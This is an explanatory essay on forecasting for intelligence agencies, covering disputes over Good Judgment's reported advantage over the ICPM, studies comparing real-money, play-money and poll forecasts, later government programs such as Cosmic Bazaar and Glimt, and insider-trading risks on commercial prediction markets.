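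The study did not measure superforecasters separately either. Good Judgment's best method, "All Surveys Logit", combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. It weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile, then made the combined forecast more extreme. The study compared these forecasts with prices from a market whose traders were government staff with security clearances. The two systems differed in both their participants and how they combined forecasts, so the 34.7 percent is the difference between the whole systems.

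The consultancy Arb Research made this criticism in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), published under the names technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb. Good Judgment's own market did about as well as the ICPM, and the average of Good Judgment's forecasters did notably worse. Only the weighted and adjusted polls were far ahead. Arb concluded that part of the gap came from how the forecasts were combined, and that combining the analysts' forecasts in the same way might have closed much of it.

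That conclusion is convincing, because Good Judgment's volunteers had no clear advantage over the analysts until the formula was applied to their forecasts. The same results partly support Ignatius. Volunteers using public information did about as well in their market as people with security clearances did in theirs, so classified information gave the analysts no visible advantage on these questions. It might matter more on other questions, since a tournament can only use those whose outcomes can be confirmed from public sources.

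Arb raised two further problems with the size of the gap. First, the researchers chose Good Judgment's best method after seeing the results of about twenty, which tends to make the winner look better than it is. They replied that several other methods were within 2 percent of it, which largely answers the objection. The second, less familiar problem is the scoring rule. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline closes early if it does happen, and each day then counts for more in that question's average. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected score by overstating the chance of an event. Good Judgment's poll forecasters had this incentive, while traders in the two markets worked under a different rule, so the comparison may have favored the polls, though nobody has shown by how much.

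In their reply for the company, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler conceded the main point, that Good Judgment had no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst, and wrote that imprecise language on its website had added to the confusion. They kept the 34.7 percent figure as a comparison of methods and tried to connect it to superforecasters indirectly, by pointing out that in the fourth year a market made up only of superforecasters was about as accurate as All Surveys Logit, which had beaten the ICPM the year before. But this argument compares results from different years and different questions, and finding no significant difference between two methods does not show that they are equally good.

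The project's own researchers helped spread the stronger claim. In a 2017 article, Mellers and colleagues cited Goldstein's study as showing that superforecasters had outperformed intelligence analysts by roughly 30 percent. Arb relied on such statements and wrote "superforecasters" in its summary. It corrected the wording after readers objected, and a company representative then confirmed that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters.

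Even a fair comparison with the ICPM would provide little evidence of how well experts forecast. In a comment on Arb's review, Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a paper on government forecasting, noted that analysts specialize and that the market let them bet on anything. A specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the ruble as a break from work. In 2010, IARPA had planned a more useful test, in which intelligence analysts would use the teams' software during the program's fourth year. In a 2022 discussion with readers, Yagudin wrote that nobody knew how well analysts would have done in a poll like Good Judgment's.

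## Why later programs chose polls and tournaments over real-money markets

None of the forecasting programs that US intelligence agencies ran after PAM used real-money betting, and most eventually did without markets too. These were separate choices, though people often treat them as one. A market can run on points, as the ICPM did, and a poll can pay its best forecasters in cash, so objections to real money don't necessarily apply to markets.

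### Does real money improve the forecasts?

Economists argued for real money on the grounds that people do more research and are more honest when they can lose something. Justin Wolfers, then an economist at Stanford, took that side in the 2003 dispute over PAM. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) describes challenging Wolfers on a Washington Post online forum. Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures, a market whose traders used play money and competed for small prizes. He bet a French wine against a Californian one that a real-money market would not forecast better than his.

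In *Prediction Markets*, Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) compared NewsFutures, a play-money exchange, with TradeSports, a real-money exchange based in Ireland, on 208 professional American football games between September and December 2003. They used the last price before noon on the day of each game. They also entered both sets of prices in an online contest against 1,947 people forecasting the same games.

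Both markets' results convert to a two-sided Brier score of 0.438. The average of the contestants' forecasts scored 0.453, and answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.5. When the season ended a few weeks later, the play-money market ranked sixth in the contest and the real-money market eighth.

The researchers suggested that the real-money and play-money markets had offsetting advantages. Real money gives traders a stronger reason to look for information, but it also gives rich traders more influence over the price, and their wealth may be inherited. In a play-money market, traders gain that influence only by having been right before.

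Football is a poor test of the first advantage because there is little left to find out. Newspapers and television cover every team in detail, and large betting markets publish odds that anyone can look up, including people who trade for points. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues acknowledged that this coverage accounted for much of the markets' accuracy. They argued that the two markets had not simply copied the bookmakers, since their prices differed from each other. But the average difference was only 3.4 percentage points, as one would expect if both stayed close to the published odds.

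Most questions that interest an intelligence agency had no published odds to copy, so someone had to research the answers. The football result therefore applies fairly well to a German election but poorly to a coup in a small country. Servan-Schreiber later said that "Money did not matter at all", which is true of those 208 games but not necessarily of questions that require original research.

Servan-Schreiber does have some evidence from politics. In 2014 he launched Hypermind, a geopolitical market that uses play money and awards $5,000 a year in prizes. He compared its daily prices with those of two real-money markets, PredictIt and Betfair, on Brexit, Donald Trump's nomination and election, and Emmanuel Macron's election. Hypermind was more accurate in all four cases, on average by 16 percent against PredictIt and 17 percent against Betfair. But four events is a very small sample, and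 he picked them because they had shocked people. A market that routinely gives unlikely outcomes a higher probability would do well on such a list even if it did worse on ordinary elections. He also earns his living from markets and polls that don't involve betting.

Sponsors had reasons to avoid real money even if it would have improved forecasts a little, and the 2004 study lists several. Many jurisdictions ban gambling or reserve it for the state, and an organization that holds other people's money has to guard against errors and fraud. Employers can hardly ask their staff to risk their own savings to improve a company forecast. The University of Iowa's election market needed a special agreement with the federal regulator to take real money from Americans, and each person could invest at most $500. A government sponsor that could get about the same accuracy from points had little reason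 to take on these burdens.

### Markets without money against polls

IARPA kept funding markets after it had ruled out payment for accuracy. George Mason University's team in ACE, which included Robin Hanson, ran DAGGRE, a market where volunteers traded for points. IARPA had excluded conventional markets, but DAGGRE let people bet on how one event would change the chance of another, which had been the central idea of PAM. IARPA then funded a successor, SciCast, for questions about science and technology, and Hanson worked on that too.

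The best comparison of markets with polls comes from the Good Judgment Project. Pavel Atanasov, Mellers, Tetlock and others published it in 2017 as *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*. Over two seasons of the tournament, they randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or a poll, so that better forecasters could not skew the results by preferring one method. The participants forecast 261 events. Traders dealt with one another, without a market maker, and the project ranked them by earnings. Poll participants stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and the project ranked them by Brier score.

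In both seasons the market price was more accurate than the plain average of the polls. The team polls became more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and good forecasters and then adjusted the result. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the teams had up to 15 members and the study left out superforecasters, so they did not produce the result. Atanasov later estimated that the polls had 10 to 20 percent less error than the market. Tetlock claimed less, telling Penn Today that polls could yield "just as much" as markets. Servan-Schreiber, the market entrepreneur, co-wrote the study.

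In the tournament's third year, Good Judgment investigated the cause of the difference. It required 535 market traders to state their own probability for an event before confirming an order. The project then used a formula fitted to earlier years to combine these probabilities, and compared the result with the market's prices on 113 yes-or-no questions. Both came from the same people, who had seen the same information.

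| Forecast | Two-sided Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent fifth only | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, moved closer to 0 or 1 | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

Almost half the improvement came from dropping old forecasts, and nearly as much came from giving more weight to people with good records. Moving the result closer to 0 or 1 added only about a tenth. A market makes the first two adjustments automatically, because its price reflects the latest trades and successful traders have more points to bet with. The plain average makes neither adjustment, which helps explain why it is less accurate than a market.

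The stated probabilities finished ahead of the price, 0.210 against 0.227, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Averaging the two still gave significantly better forecasts than the price alone, so the traders knew things that the price did not reflect. Traders saw the current price before they stated a probability and could borrow from it, so the experiment does not show that a poll could have replaced the market. The 2017 study avoids that problem because it assigned people at random, and those in the polls did not see a market price.

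In both experiments, polls did best when the outcome was still far off. In the third-year test, prices were more accurate in the last days before a question closed, and stated probabilities were more accurate months earlier. The stated probabilities had this early advantage mainly because they better separated events that would happen from events that would not. The data gave little support to a common explanation, that traders dislike tying up their points. On that account, prices of likely events stay too low because someone who buys a near-certain contract at 90 waits months to gain 10. Greater accuracy early on is more useful to an intelligence agency than greater accuracy near the end, because officials still have time to act.

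The weights depend on forecasters' records, which a new program does not have. Until enough questions have closed, its organizers can discard old forecasts but cannot tell which forecasters are good. In the third-year test, the version of the poll that discarded old forecasts but did not use these weights was less accurate than the market.

The market operator Seer rejects the whole comparison in *An article shows a method over performing prediction market*, arguing that people who compete for points and a place on a leaderboard are not in a real market. Seer adds that Good Judgment could easily have used cash, since it gave participants $250 anyway, but the project could not have made that money depend on results because IARPA had forbidden bidders to pay for accuracy. Seer is right, however, that the tournament never tested a real-money market. The conclusion that polls would beat one therefore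 also depends on the football study, and that study is least informative about the obscure questions on which money might matter most.

*Prediction Without Markets*, by Goel, Reeves and colleagues, comes closer to a direct comparison, testing markets against polls and statistical models on thousands of sporting events and films. On football games, betting markets were only slightly more accurate than polls, and very simple models were nearly as accurate as either. The same difficulty applies, because football fans who answer a poll have usually seen the betting odds.

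### The practical arguments

The case for polls rested on practical concerns as well as accuracy. *Keeping Score*, a 2021 paper from Perry World House, set out four practical objections to markets inside government. Its lead author, Michael Horowitz, had used *Good judgment in forecasting international affairs and an invitation for season 3* in late 2013 to present Good Judgment's work to the public and invite readers to join. His connection to the project is a reason to check the paper's objections against the market advocates' replies.

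Thin trading is the most familiar of the four. Few people have access to a classified network, and fewer want to trade on it, so a price may go stale for lack of trades. Hanson used a market maker to address this in PAM, but a market maker cannot supply knowledge that nobody on the network has. In Good Judgment's own market, 50 of the 535 traders placed 60 percent of the orders.

Market advocates disagree about how much thin trading matters. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* points out that the trials at Google, Microsoft, the CIA and elsewhere were all small, and that markets become more accurate as more people bet. On that view, governments have never given markets a proper trial, and thin trading is a strong objection to classified ones, because an agency cannot give tens of thousands of people security clearances just to make a market more accurate. Servan-Schreiber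 thinks accuracy depends on a market's design rather than its size, and cites Hypermind's results against much larger rivals. If he is right, thin trading is a weak objection to markets.

*Keeping Score* also objected that a market's rankings mix skill at trading with skill at forecasting. A trader can make money by guessing which way a price will move and selling before the event is decided. In Good Judgment's third-year market, the correlation between traders' earnings and the accuracy of their stated probabilities was 0.55, so earnings were a rough guide to who forecast well. This doesn't matter to an agency that wants only the price, but one that wants to find its best forecasters and put them in teams, as Good Judgment did, needs a score for each person, which a poll supplies directly.

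The third objection is that a market does not reward people for sharing what they know. A trader with a good source gains by keeping quiet until they have finished buying. Advocates can answer that the price passes on the information, and that traders who have finished buying profit from persuading everyone else. But an analyst cannot tell from a price of 70 why traders think the event is likely, and the people who spoke to Samotin and colleagues had complained about forecasts that came without reasons. Polls do not automatically solve this, because if an agency ranks people individually, anyone who explains a forecast helps a rival. Good Judgment got people to share by putting them in teams, so the objection supports teamwork rather than polls as such.

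Finally, a person who has bet on an event has a reason to influence it. A desk officer who stands to win money if talks collapse has less reason to help them succeed. Advocates reply that small stakes create little temptation, and that using points removes the financial temptation altogether. Some reputational temptation remains, but forecasters in a poll have that too, so the objection applies to betting with money but hardly to markets in general.

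The two best practical reasons for a government to prefer a poll are unrelated to gambling. The stronger one is that a poll gives each forecaster an individual score, and the other is that it is hard to find enough traders for a small market.

### What governments set up after ACE

IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, combined people's forecasts with those of computer models. In 2020, a Georgetown University center started Foretell, which asked the public for probabilities on questions about technology and security. Foretell became INFER, which later moved to the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government.

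Britain's government launched Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to estimate, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, by a former intelligence officer, counts more than 10,000 forecasts by 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries, an average of about eight each, though about 200 people took part regularly. Participants forecast anonymously, used only public information, and had 30 to 40 questions open at a time.

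The site ranks people by accuracy and lets them vote for one another's comments, which gives them some reason to explain their reasoning. According to Arc Digital, similar American competitions inspired the site. The British government does not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the forecasts are accurate or whether ministers read them.

US intelligence agencies had no active tournaments of their own when Arc Digital's article appeared, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Tetlock said this was because the tournaments had made experienced professionals look bad. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo for the administration that took office in 2025, urged the Director of National Intelligence to resume work on crowd forecasting. It blamed internal politics for earlier failures, as Samotin's interviewees had, but it also criticized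 the tournaments, saying IARPA had given up policy relevance to get many questions that were quick to write and easy to settle. The memo proposed that officials who would use the forecasts help write the questions, and suggested that RAND's forecasting group or MITRE, another government-funded research center, run a pilot.

The most ambitious program still active in 2026 is Glimt, a prediction poll run by the Swedish Defense Research Agency and the government of Ukraine. Servan-Schreiber reported in July 2026 that forecasts from its 20,000 volunteers go directly to Ukrainian intelligence. He believes no state had used a public crowd's forecasts this way during a war before. Good evidence on whether the forecasts have changed any decision would be more useful than another comparison of Brier scores.

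Even Servan-Schreiber's company, Hypermind, has used polls. A year before Covid-19 appeared, it ran one on infectious diseases for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, with 500 public-health professionals from 88 countries and a few dozen of Hypermind's best forecasters. The project's leader later told Congress that the crowd typically predicted outcomes correctly about three weeks ahead.

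### Commercial markets and military secrets

While governments used polls, private companies built the large real-money markets that PAM's critics had objected to. By October 2026, Americans had staked more than $1.4 billion on that year's midterm elections alone, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Betting on Democracy* (2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these exchanges, withdrew a proposed ban on election markets and joined the Justice Department in suing nine states that had tried to enforce their gambling laws against prediction markets. The legality of the exchanges is now at issue in about 120 lawsuits in 28 states.

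Servan-Schreiber lists three recent scandals around Kalshi and Polymarket, the leading exchanges: suspected insider trading on military operations, manipulated temperature readings, and threats to journalists. These only partly resemble what Wyden and Dorgan warned about in 2003.

Wyden feared that terrorists would bet on their own attacks. An insider to a military operation is more likely to be someone on the side carrying it out, such as an officer or official who knows the date of a raid. Both would be trading on a secret plan, and their profit would depend on how much they could stake. PAM would have limited each bet to $100 at most, so the profit in Wyden's example could not have exceeded $1,900. A $50,000 bet at the same price on another exchange would make a profit of $950,000. Suspicious bets on a large commercial exchange are therefore weak evidence of whether PAM, with its low limit,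 would have tempted anyone.

They do show a risk that people debating PAM in 2003 mostly overlooked. An insider who buys heavily pushes up a price that everyone can see, including the target of the raid. PAM's sponsors wanted a public market because it might reveal what well-informed people abroad knew, but it could also have revealed what well-informed Americans knew about their own government's plans. The ICPM avoided this problem by keeping its prices on a classified network, which would have worked even if analysts had traded for money.

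A well-timed bet is also weak evidence of a leak. When thousands of people bet on whether a country will be attacked, some will buy just before the attack by luck or because they read the public signs well. To prove a leak, investigators need to connect the trader to the secret. Even a proven leak would not show that anyone carried out the attack to win a bet.

The manipulation of temperature readings is closer to that fear, because it interfered with the measurement that decides a contract. Doing this is far easier than changing the weather, and easier than starting a war. Threatening journalists could serve the same purpose on any exchange that uses news reports to settle contracts. The ICPM's administrators also relied on news reports, but its traders had only points to gain.

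Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon and Representative Jamie Raskin have proposed a law to ban bets on war, elections, sports and government activity. The Council on Foreign Relations, in a report on elections, recommends keeping the markets but defining insider trading more clearly, making traders disclose large positions, and pressing offshore exchanges to adopt US standards. Disclosure would make it riskier for an official to bet on a secret operation, but it would also discourage the informed foreigners PAM had hoped to attract by promising anonymity.
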